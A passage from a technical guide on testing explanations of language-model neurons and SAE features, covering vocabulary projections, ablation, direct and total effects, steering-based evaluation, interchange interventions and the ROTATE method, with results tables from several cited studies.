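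The cosine is a limited measure of meaning. A neuron that promotes " there" after "here or" has output weights roughly at right angles to both input vectors, even though "here" and "there" are closely related. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that a neuron writes the same concept it reads, as the Ireland and Dublin example shows. It is best to identify the neuron's topic from the tokens first, then use the cosine to decide between strengthening and removal.

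Before concluding that a neuron suppresses the tokens in its explanation, the analyst should check that its activations on the example texts were positive. Negative activations swap the promoted and suppressed tokens, so the explanation may match after all.

### Explanations that cover only part of the neuron

An explanation can be correct but too narrow. The promoted tokens then include its words along with many others from a wider class, as with the birdwatching feature. Testing the neuron on text about the rest of the class can show whether the input explanation needs to be broadened. If the neuron activates on that text too, the input explanation is too narrow. If it doesn't, the input explanation can stay as it is, and only the output is broader.

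Neuronpedia lists three explanations of different breadth for one neuron in GPT-2 small: "the term next", "'next' when indicating future time periods" and "words and phrases related to future time periods". None has a score. If the neuron promoted " week", " month" and " year", those tokens would fit all three explanations, either as names for the concept or as words that come after "next". The neuron's activations would show which explanation is right, because "next door" should activate it only under the first and "in the coming weeks" only under the third.

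A larger gap arises when the example texts all come from one kind of source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older Google model that encodes whole sentences, and the units they studied were single coordinates of its final hidden state, not MLP neurons. For each unit, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four datasets. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates of historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects from pockets, coats and briefcases.

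Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the units' top-activating sets, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns just as often as units did (82%). A consistent theme in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the theme is the unit's only role, or even that the unit is special.

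Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for this. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's representation space, and nearby sentences within a region tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will often be neighbours, so they share a topic whether or not the direction encodes it. With another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different region and share a different topic.

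If a neuron's explanation describes a pattern found in only one kind of text, the promoted tokens may have a clear theme that the explanation misses, or several themes of which it covers only one. The analyst should collect activating texts from other sources and check whether they show a new pattern that fits the tokens. Neo and colleagues argue that next-token neurons are less prone to this illusion, because the predicted token stays the same across contexts. They drew their prompts from a collection of several datasets, and the top prompts for each neuron they tabulated came from at least two of those datasets. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations were confined to one kind of text.

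The promoted tokens can also help find activating text that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 SAE features of Gemma-2 that had no known activating text, using the tokens and descriptions from the output side. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt of one sampled token after the start-of-text marker was enough. The low rate for MLP features suggests the method may not work well for neurons, but trying the promoted tokens as input takes little computation.

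### Separating a wrong explanation from the other cases

An input explanation is wrong if text that fits it fails to activate the neuron. Finding that the neuron promotes unrelated tokens doesn't show this, so the analyst has to test the explanation on new text. Avrahamy and colleagues have a language model write 40 examples that fit an explanation and 40 that do not, and record the neuron's highest activation in each. They accept the explanation if a statistical test shows higher activations on the fitting examples. Failing this test is good evidence against an input explanation, but passing it only shows that the explanation predicts activation better than chance.

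A neuron can pass this test and still promote tokens that fit neither the explanation nor the words that come next, in which case it may act mainly through later layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case among learned features in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They trained small additional networks to reproduce what reasoning training had changed in the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the resulting features promote words of hesitation such as "wait", while others activate almost only at fixed formatting positions in the prompt. They then added the features to a version of the model that almost never hesitates. It wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens with the formatting features alone, 1.5 times with the hesitation features alone, and 8.2 times with both. The explanation "formatting in the prompt" correctly describes what activates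 a formatting feature, but that explanation and a list of the tokens the feature directly promotes may not reveal its contribution to "wait".

The table assumes a positive activation and an informative projection.

| Diagnosis | What the tokens look like | Observation that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation names the current token, and the neuron predicts the next one | The top tokens are plausible continuations of the activating text; the current token may be at the bottom | The same promoted token follows the peaks in unrelated contexts |
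| The neuron suppresses the concept | Words for the concept are at the bottom, and the top is often arbitrary | A negative input-output cosine, and lower logits for those words when the neuron is active |
| The explanation is narrower than the output | Words for the concept are at the top, among others from a wider class | Activations on text about the rest of the class show whether the input is broader too |
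| The explanation covers one of several roles | The top has another clear theme, or several | Activating text from other datasets has a pattern that fits the missing theme |
| The explanation is wrong | The top has a clear theme with no link to the explanation or to likely continuations | New text that fits the explanation does not activate the neuron |

More than one row can apply to a neuron. The sign of the activation and the tokens after the peaks are worth checking first, since both checks need only the existing activation data. If the original examples came from a single source, an analyst should also collect text from other datasets before calling the explanation wrong, though this takes more work.

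### Why a match does not prove an explanation complete

A list of the top 50 tokens can leave out a whole concept. Suppose a neuron gives 50 words about war a score of 2.0, 50 words about sport a score of 1.5, and every other token a score near zero. The list contains only war words, so the explanation "war" gets a perfect score. But whenever the neuron is active, it raises the logit of each sports word three quarters as much as that of each war word.

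Real neurons often combine concepts in this way. Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They split each neuron's weights into parts, described the parts separately, and combined the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating text, including those made with Transluce's method. They beat descriptions based on both activating text and projected tokens by a similar margin. Longer descriptions may have an advantage in such comparisons. But removing a single part from a neuron's weights disabled some of its activations and left others intact, which suggests that the parts are real.

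An explanation can also match a feature's input tokens and still be incomplete. The explanation "war" fits the tokens of the business feature perfectly but leaves out business. Agreement between the input and output sides also doesn't mean that a feature has much influence on the output, as the poor steering results in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* show.

If an analyst suspects a hidden concept, removing the matched tokens from the list and reading the next batch may not reveal it. Avrahamy and colleagues tried a version of this on Gemma-2 neurons, repeatedly taking the top tokens and then masking them, and the method performed no better than chance.

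## Testing the output claim by changing the neuron's activation

The vocabulary projection covers only the neuron's direct effect. To measure the total effect, both direct and indirect, the analyst changes the neuron's activation while the model runs and observes how the logits or the generated text change.

Changing a neuron's activation takes little code. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's investment bias, inserts a function just before an MLP layer applies its output weights. The function adds a constant to one activation and leaves the others unchanged. A similar function can set the activation to any value, including zero. The weights stay the same, so removing the function restores the model.

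### Ablating the neuron on its activating text

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the text. The analyst runs the model on texts that strongly activate the neuron and records the logits at each activation peak, then repeats the run with the activation at the peak replaced. Subtracting the first set of logits from the second and averaging over the texts gives the average change in each token's logit. If the projection is a good guide to the total effect, the logits of the promoted tokens should fall the most. In the toy example from earlier, with an activation of 3 and a norm scale of 2, setting the activation to zero should lower the logit of " war" by 2.4 and raise that of " cat" by 1.2.

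*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four replacement values for MLP neurons: zero, the neuron's average over a separate set of prompts, its activation on some other prompt (resampling), and its activation on a deliberately chosen prompt (patching). The choice affects what the result means. Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 3 and averages 2.5 on ordinary text. Zero ablation at the peak removes the full 3, most of which is also present on ordinary text. Mean ablation removes only the 0.5 specific to the activating text.

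Zero ablation can also disturb the final normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared types of ablation on attention heads and found that zero ablation changed the length of the residual stream vector the most, by around 5% for one last-layer head. That change rescales every logit, including those of tokens the head does not promote. Mean ablation is still the safer default for neurons, although one neuron usually adds much less to the residual stream than a head does.

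The test also depends on which token positions are changed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) ablates neurons at every token position except the first, while *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. A neuron directly affects the logits only at the position where it is active, so ablating a single position gives the fairer comparison with the projection. Ablating every position also removes information that attention heads would have carried to later positions.

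The same study subtracts the logit of one alternative from the logit of the correct answer and measures how much this difference shrinks. The subtraction cancels any shift that all tokens share. To test a neuron's explanation, the analyst can use the average logit of the predicted tokens minus the average over the vocabulary.

### Separating the direct effect from the indirect effect

Replacing the activation in place gives the total effect, because every later layer then works with the altered residual stream. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, describes how to isolate the direct effect. The model runs normally, and only at the end does the analyst subtract the component's real output from the residual stream and add the ablated output. For a neuron with activation $a$, replacement value $a'$ and output weights $w$,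 the final residual stream vector $r$ becomes

$$r' = r - (a - a')\,w .$$

The direct effect is the difference between the logits obtained by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to $r'$ and to $r$. The later layers have already run with the real activation, so the change does not affect their outputs. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. If ablating the toy neuron directly lowers " war" by 2.4 but the total drop is only 0.8, the later layers have offset 1.6 of the direct drop. If the total drop is 4, they were amplifying the neuron's output.

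This measurement also tests the projection, because it uses the model's real normalisation instead of a fixed scale. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made the comparison for neurons that help GPT-2 choose a year later than one it has just read. The study replaced the neurons' outputs with their values on sentences whose first year ended in "01", but only on the direct path to the logits. Patching the ten most important neurons of MLP layer 10 together gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects, and the study concluded that its projections had reflected those effects accurately. This gives some support for using the projection, but it covers only one task and one layer of a small model.

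The total effect is harder to predict. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. It used patching to measure the total effects of the 45 components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) with the largest direct effects on the answer. The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one attention head had a large total effect because it influenced other heads that pick the answer's letter. An indirect effect can in principle cancel or even reverse a direct effect.

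*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* compared total and direct effects and found no significant difference for random neurons. This result does not contradict the previous point. The paper's direct effect excluded only changes in the final normalisation, so the comparison does not show that effects through later layers are small.

A neuron in the last layer has no later layers to act through, so its direct and total effects on the logits at its own position must be identical, up to rounding, if the analyst recomputes the normalisation in both measurements. Running the code on a few such neurons first is a good way to find errors.

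### Raising the activation with TokenChange

An analyst can also raise the activation on text unrelated to the explanation. TokenChange, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, runs the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each and records the logits at every position. It then clamps the neuron's activation, fixing it at a high value regardless of the text, and records the logits again. Averaging the change in each token's logit over all positions and excerpts gives a ranked list of tokens, like the one from the vocabulary projection. An explainer model describes the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

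The direct part of the change is nearly the same in every excerpt, apart from the norm scale. The indirect part varies with the text, so the average keeps only the effects that later layers produce consistently. Even with the indirect part included, TokenChange descriptions of SAE features often resembled those from the projection, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual comparison. For the feature that activates on political events and promotes units of time, TokenChange also found tokens for weeks and weekends, along with some programming markup. The researchers estimate that finding tokens this way for Gemma-2 2B's MLP features takes about 1/400 of the computation needed to collect activating texts.

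Using random excerpts weakens the test if a neuron's effect depends on context. A neuron that contributes to "trade war" may have a different effect in a recipe, where it would normally be inactive. Liu and colleagues therefore intervene on SAE features only in contexts where the feature is already active. They also revised their output score twice. The first version rewarded a description for covering the affected tokens, so a description broad enough to cover every token could score well.

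For neurons, it makes sense to run TokenChange on both random excerpts and activating text. If the promoted tokens gain in the random excerpts but not in the activating text, later layers may be counteracting the neuron in the contexts its explanation describes.

### Steering the model and judging the text

The third procedure tests whether a description fits what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the model three short openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") and let it generate up to 25 tokens after each, with the neuron or SAE feature clamped at every position. They do this at four clamping values, two positive and two negative, which produces a set of 12 texts. Clamping two randomly chosen features in the same way produces two more sets. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets and chooses the set that fits best. The description passes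 if the judge picks the set produced by clamping the neuron or feature it describes. Random guessing would succeed one third of the time.

They match the strength of the interventions across the three sets, because otherwise the judge might simply pick the set that looked most altered. They measure strength with KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, and choose clamping values that move the model's next-token distribution by 0.25 and 0.5 on average over the openings. In the toy example, an activation of 3 raised " war" from 20% to 77%, a divergence of about 0.8. Half that activation would raise it to 49%, a divergence of about 0.25.

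When clamping works, its effect is easy to recognise. Clamping a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions" led the model to complain about an epidemic of flies in restaurants and an invasion of worms in a barn. Negative clamping values produced text about unrelated subjects, so half of each set may contain little that could match a description of promoted tokens. This makes the test harder.

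The judge outperformed three graduate students who did the same task for 100 features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many short texts.

### What the descriptions scored

The experiment covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (80 per layer). Each feature and neuron received three descriptions, based on its activating text, its vocabulary projection and TokenChange. Every description went through the steering test and the input test described earlier. The input test compared the average activation on five sentences that fit the description with the average on five neutral ones.

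The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with 95% confidence intervals of between 1.4 and 2.9 points either way.

| Described units | Input: activating text | Input: projection | Input: TokenChange | Output: activating text | Output: projection | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream SAE features | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
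| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE features | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream SAE features | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE features | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream SAE features | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE features | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

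For the neurons, the descriptions from activating text did barely better than chance on the output test. If a judge either recognises the right set or guesses, a score of $S$ implies a recognition rate of

$$\frac{S - 1/3}{2/3},$$

which is about 5% for descriptions from activating text, 16% for TokenChange and 19% for the projection. Transluce's more elaborate descriptions of the same neurons reached 89.8 on the input test but only 39.0 on the output test, or a recognition rate of about 9%. Better input explanations therefore did little to improve the account of the output.

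The high input scores for neurons should be read with some caution. SAE features are exactly zero on most text, so a wrong description usually produces two averages of zero, which counts as a failure. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so a wrong description passes by chance about half the time. The 71.2 for projected tokens is well above that level, but it doesn't mean that the projection predicts a neuron's input better than an SAE feature's.

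Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions do better on the output test across all models and feature types. Their table supports this for the Llama neurons and for Gemma's residual stream features. For Llama's residual stream features, however, the projection did clearly worse than activating text, and several other differences are within the margin of error. (Descriptions that combined sources generally did best.)

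MLP features and neurons scored lower on the output test than residual stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer with. Descriptions from the projection did worse in early layers than in later ones, as one would expect if early neurons act mostly through later layers.

They warn that the output test is fairly noisy, and compensate with large samples. An analyst checking one neuron doesn't have a large sample. Suppose a correct description passes 60% of the time and a wrong one 33%. A pass multiplies the odds that the description is right by only 1.8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.6. Repeating the test with new openings and new comparison features gives somewhat more evidence, although the trials are not fully independent.

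Scores can also depend heavily on the layer. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same output test to SAE features with a newer evaluator model. Five methods of writing descriptions, including two that used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 33% and 40% at one layer of Gemma-2 27B and between 61% and 68% at another. When every method scores close to chance, the problem is more likely to be the steering at that layer than the wording of the descriptions.

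### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues asked a different causal question about OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons: whether the model uses a neuron to represent the concept in its explanation. They also tested explanations from the best-scored 0.6% against inputs. Precision, the share of strings fitting the explanation that activated the neuron, was 0.64, and recall, the share of activating strings that fitted the explanation, was 0.50. Some of the errors followed an obvious pattern. A neuron that OpenAI's method explained as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not activate on days when "on" was missing. Another, explained as small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on major ones.

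The causal test uses an interchange intervention. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The analyst runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", copies the neuron's activation and inserts it into the 2023 run. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs in which the output changes as expected.

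Huang and colleagues built two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names, time expressions and plurals. Explanations mentioning these concepts cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. They confirmed that GPT-2 XL could solve each task and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. Because changing a single neuron might have too little effect, they also intervened on groups, from 1% of a layer's neurons to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways: by the confidence of the GPT-4 explanation, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept, and at random.

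On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. Only neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's causal effect, so the method could detect effects when many relevant neurons changed together. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as the explanation predicted on any task tested.

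A null result for one neuron is evidence against the claim that the neuron alone carries a concept in that task. As Huang and colleagues argue, each further failed task weakens the claim. But the score counts only changes to the model's top answer. If the logit for 2024 is 6 higher than the logit for 2001, and changing the neuron's activation narrows the gap by 0.5, the answer stays the same and the neuron scores zero, even though twenty neurons with the same effect would together have changed the answer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons relevant to a task are spread across the model, and that related concepts tend to share them.

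The null result is also weak evidence about which tokens the neuron promotes. A neuron can raise the logit of every year equally without carrying information about which year comes next. The output explanation "promotes years" would then be correct, even though swapping the neuron's activation between two prompts about years might change nothing. To test that explanation, the analyst should compare the logits of years with those of other tokens.

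Changing a single neuron's activation can sometimes change a model's answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examined questions that give a city, such as Dallas, and ask for the capital of its state. The neuron with the highest estimated influence in a "say a capital" group had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of examples. This neuron, like the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, came from a search for influential neurons, so it shows that such neurons exist but not that they are common.

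### How steering can mislead

Setting the activation too high makes the model produce degenerate text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried divergences of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma-2 features, got similar scores but more degenerate text, and kept the lower values. For example, a feature for buying and downloading products made the model repeat "purchase" over and over. A judge could easily match that output to the description, although the model would hardly ever write it in normal use.

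Matching the divergence alone doesn't prevent this. A neuron with small output weights may need an activation many times its natural maximum to reach 0.25, and later layers may respond to such a value in ways they never would otherwise. The analyst should record the highest activation found in ordinary text and report the clamping value as a multiple of it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chooses the strength separately for each SAE feature by trying 20 values and keeping the one with the best rating. This is sensible for steering, but when testing an explanation it gives a wrong description 20 chances to score well, so the final score has to come from prompts that weren't used to choose the strength.

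A large change to the residual stream in any direction can also alter the text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies directions that control a model's output language, therefore repeats its interventions with random directions scaled to the same length. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives a judge three outputs in hidden order, one each from the unmodified model, the steered feature and a random direction of matching length. The judge rates how strongly the concept appears from 0 to 4 and flags broken text separately. For a neuron, the length of the matching random vector is the size of the change in activation times $\lVert w\rVert$. This control takes little extra work and is worth including even when the analyst also uses other neurons for comparison.

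As in blind matching, randomly chosen comparison neurons are often too easy to rule out, so the analyst should also include some whose projections are similar to the tested neuron's. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar step for input explanations, using the SAE features that activate on the most similar text as comparisons. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) avoids comparison features by testing whether a description fits the text better when the feature is steered than when it is ablated.

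Other parts of the model can also hide a neuron's effect. *The Hydra Effect* describes self-repair, in which other layers compensate for a disabled one. Alternatively, if several neurons promote " war" in the same contexts, ablating one may change little because the rest still promote it, even if none of them responds to the ablation. Comparing the direct and total effects distinguishes these cases. A direct drop of 2.4 with a total drop of 0.8 indicates compensation, whereas equal drops that leave the top answer unchanged suggest that other neurons already promoted it enough to keep it on top. Ablating a group of neurons with similar projections can confirm the second explanation.

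### When the projection and the intervention disagree

The table assumes that the analyst has checked the sign of the activation and tested the code on last-layer neurons.

| Observation | Likely meaning | What the output explanation can claim |
|---|---|---|
| The projection and the direct effect agree, but the total effect is much smaller | Later layers compensate | The neuron directly promotes these tokens, with little net effect on this text |
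| The direct and total effects have opposite signs | Later layers reverse the neuron's contribution | Both effects, stated separately |
| The projection has no theme, but the total effect does | The neuron works through later layers | The tokens from the total effect, described as such |
| The projection and the measured direct effect disagree | The gain is missing or applied twice, or the neuron acts mainly on the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do | Nothing until the analyst finds the cause |
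| Ablation lowers the promoted tokens, but the steering test fails | The clamping value was unsuitable, or the effect is too small for a judge to see in the text | The promoted tokens, on the evidence of the logits |
| Steering produces the concept, but ablation changes little | The activation was unnaturally high, or other neurons do the same work | The neuron can promote the concept, but the model may not depend on it |

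When ablation and steering give conflicting results about what a neuron does in ordinary use, ablation deserves more weight because it starts from an activation the model produced. Steering is more informative about what would happen if someone used the neuron to control the model.

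## Rewriting an incomplete explanation

A revised explanation should describe the text that activates the neuron separately from the tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses, because the two claims rest on different evidence and one can be wrong while the other is right. It should also give the sign of activation for which both claims hold, the evidence for each, and what remains unexplained. A gated neuron with strong activations of both signs needs a separate description for each sign.

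For the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, the rewritten explanation might read: "At positive activations, this neuron responds to tokens that come just before ' an' (based on the 20 texts in Neuroscope that activate it most strongly) and directly promotes ' an' and its spelling variants (based on its output weights and on patching with one pair of prompts). We don't know how much the model depends on this neuron in other text."

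The word "directly" limits the output claim to what the projection supports. If ablation gave a different total effect, the output entry should give both effects. If neither the projection nor an intervention showed a clear effect, the output entry should read "none found", because repeating the input description there would look like a second finding. The last entry lets a reader tell a neuron with one narrow role from one that nobody has finished studying.

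### Combining activating text with projected tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried three ways of combining input and output evidence. The first pooled the raw evidence by giving the explainer model the five strongest texts and the projected tokens in a single prompt, under separate headings. The prompt asked for one or two sentences on what triggers the neuron and what it does once triggered. Its worked example described a neuron that finds verbs ending in "-ing" and then outputs words about direction or movement. In the second, the explainer described each source separately, and the researchers joined the descriptions end to end. In the third, a language model merged the separate descriptions into one summary, which did worse than the other two methods on every measure.

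The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test and the output test. A description passes the input test if sentences that fit it activate the feature more than neutral sentences do. It passes the output test if a judge matches it to text generated while steering the feature. All rows are for SAE features. The combined descriptions use activating text, the vocabulary projection and TokenChange. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±2.3 to ±2.9 percentage points.

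| SAE features | Input: activating text alone | Input: pooled | Input: concatenated | Output: activating text alone | Output: pooled | Output: concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 50.2 | 24.4 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Pooling raised the input score by 6 to 16 points, so output evidence can improve even descriptions of what activates a feature. For Gemma-2's SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that combined descriptions beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points on both tests. They also report that concatenation was consistently best on outputs, but in the table it leads only for the Llama features and is level with pooling on GPT-2. On the input test, two of concatenation's three scores are far below those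 for activating text alone.

On the input test, the gains were much smaller for neurons. On the 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pooling all three sources gave an input score of 86.2, against 85.6 for activating text alone, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Concatenation scored 84.9. Transluce's descriptions, which use only activating text, scored highest at 89.8.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the two methods have different strengths because their descriptions differ in format. A longer, more informative description gives a language model more chances to write a sentence containing an activating token, while a judge can more easily match a concise description to steered text. But they treat the pooled descriptions as the longer ones, which is odd because the prompt for those asks for one or two sentences, while a concatenated description contains three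 separate descriptions.

Another explanation is that a concatenated description doesn't mark which part concerns the input. A model writing test sentences from it will probably write some about the output concept, and those may not activate the feature. The mixture does less harm in the output test, because a judge needs only one part to match. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the analyst can avoid the trade-off by keeping separate entries for input and output and using each only in its own test.

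People also preferred the pooled descriptions. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B on how well they captured each feature's inputs and outputs, and the pooled ones scored highest on both. Their quality depended on the wording of the explainer's prompt, which matters for anyone reusing the method.

### Using promoted tokens to find new inputs

The promoted tokens can also be used to choose text to try when an input explanation looks too narrow. The largest test of this idea used "dead" SAE features, which had no known activating text and made up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 SAEs. For each sampled feature, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write 150 sentences from the output-side descriptions. They also built 1,450 sequences of 1 to 32 tokens, each after a start-of-text marker. They drew these tokens from both ends of the feature's token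 lists because a feature might respond to a concept it suppresses. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

The prompts revived 576 of about 1,726 features. The paper gives the sample size as 1,850, but its percentages imply the lower figure. Of the revived features, 423 needed only the start marker and one other token, and the sentences written by the language model account for 70.

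In one of these 70 or so cases, the projection showed that a residual stream feature in layer 23 promotes words about games and players, which suggested that the feature is about games. Tests on the input and output sides supported this. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature, and clamping it to a high value made the model write about game balance and a football video game.

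The success rate of 62% for residual stream features (against 9% for MLP features) probably overstates how often promoted tokens lead to meaningful inputs. Each feature had about 1,600 prompts and any activation counted as a success, so some features would have passed by luck, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly chosen tokens. A single token after a start marker is also unlike ordinary text, so a success shows that the feature can activate but gives little evidence of when it does so in use.

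A test on neurons needs a stricter threshold than nonzero activation, because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero. One option is to count a success only when a prompt's activation is in the top 1% of the neuron's activations on ordinary text, and to test the same number of random tokens for comparison. The test should also include phrases that end just before a promoted token. For a next-token neuron that promotes "behalf", the useful prompt is "on", and "behalf" itself may not activate the neuron.

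Liu and colleagues avoid guessing which tokens to try by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recording which ones activate the feature. For one SAE feature, this and the follow-up scans process about 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over a text collection. After refinement, explanations that started from this evidence had an input score of 88.5% on 100 features, slightly below the 91.4% for explanations that started from Neuronpedia's activating texts. The method is least suited to neurons that respond to long phrases, since a template of two or three tokens can't contain one.

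### Splitting a neuron that mixes concepts

Sometimes no single description fits, because the neuron's weights combine several concepts. ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, splits a weight vector $w$ into directions that each have a clearer vocabulary projection. It builds on the finding that neurons with a coherent projection tend to have heavy-tailed token scores (high kurtosis). ROTATE searches near $w$ for a vector $v$, called a vocabulary channel, whose token scores $Uv$ have heavier tails.

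The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\bigr) + \left(1-\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right),$$

where Kurt is excess kurtosis. The first term rewards heavy tails. The second is a penalty for leaving the original vector, and it rises from 0 when $v$ points the same way as $w$ to 1 when the two are at right angles. Without the penalty, the search would drift to whichever direction has the highest kurtosis, even if that direction had nothing to do with the neuron.

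The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In a search over settings, 0.3 worked best. At that value, a direction at right angles to $w$ scores higher than $w$ only if its $1+\mathrm{Kurt}$ is about 28 times as large (because $e^{1/0.3} \approx 28$). Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 made the channels more distinct from one another, but together they accounted for less of the original vector.

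ROTATE does not adjust $v$ directly. It learns a vector $h$ and reflects $w$ in the plane perpendicular to $h$, using the matrix

$$R = I - \frac{2hh^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}, \qquad v = Rw .$$

If $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (-2, 4)$, their dot product is 10 and the squared length of $h$ is 20, so $v = w - h = (5, 0)$. Both $w$ and $v$ have length 5, and the cosine between them is 0.6, which gives a penalty of 0.4. A reflection preserves the length of $w$, and a suitable $h can turn $w$ to any direction, so the method needs to learn only one number per dimension of the residual stream. A reflection isn't strictly a rotation, despite the method's name. Two reflections in a row make a true rotation, but using two gave practically the same results.

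The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Mask the known glitch tokens, which means setting their scores to zero whenever the method computes kurtosis.
2. Start from a random $h$ and adjust it by gradient descent, for at most 3,000 steps, to reduce $\mathcal{L}$. The resulting $v$ is a channel.
3. Mask every token whose score on this channel is far from the mean (more than four standard deviations in the best setting).
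4. Return to step 2 with the original $w$ and a new random $h$. The experiments used 50 rounds per vector.

Masking makes the later rounds useful. On 50 neurons from one Gemma-2 layer, 20 rounds without masking kept finding the same dominant direction and together accounted for only 19% of the length of $w$, compared with 78% with masking. Subtracting each channel from $w$ before the next round, the usual approach in related statistical methods, reconstructed the vector less well than masking, which leaves $w$ intact and changes only which tokens count towards kurtosis.

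The channels are also fairly stable. In four runs from different random starting points, again on 50 Gemma-2 neurons, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Splitting one weight vector for each of the 9,216 neurons in a Gemma-2 2B layer takes about 3.8 hours on one H100 GPU, and a sample of 100 neurons takes less than half an hour.

A simpler method than ROTATE, repeatedly taking the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection and masking them, did far worse. Avrahamy and colleagues tried it on the gate vectors of 20 Gemma-2 neurons, and only 10% of the resulting descriptions predicted what activates the neuron, compared with 46–47% for ROTATE's channels. In a second test, a judge had to match an activating text to one of five descriptions. The judge chose the right one 4% of the time with the simpler method and 55–60% of the time with ROTATE's channels. Guessing would give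 20%.

Successive lists probably fail because they all come from one ranking. Tokens 51 to 100 fit the same mixture of concepts slightly less well than the first 50 do, so they don't necessarily belong to a second concept. ROTATE instead computes a new ranking in every round.

### What the channels explain

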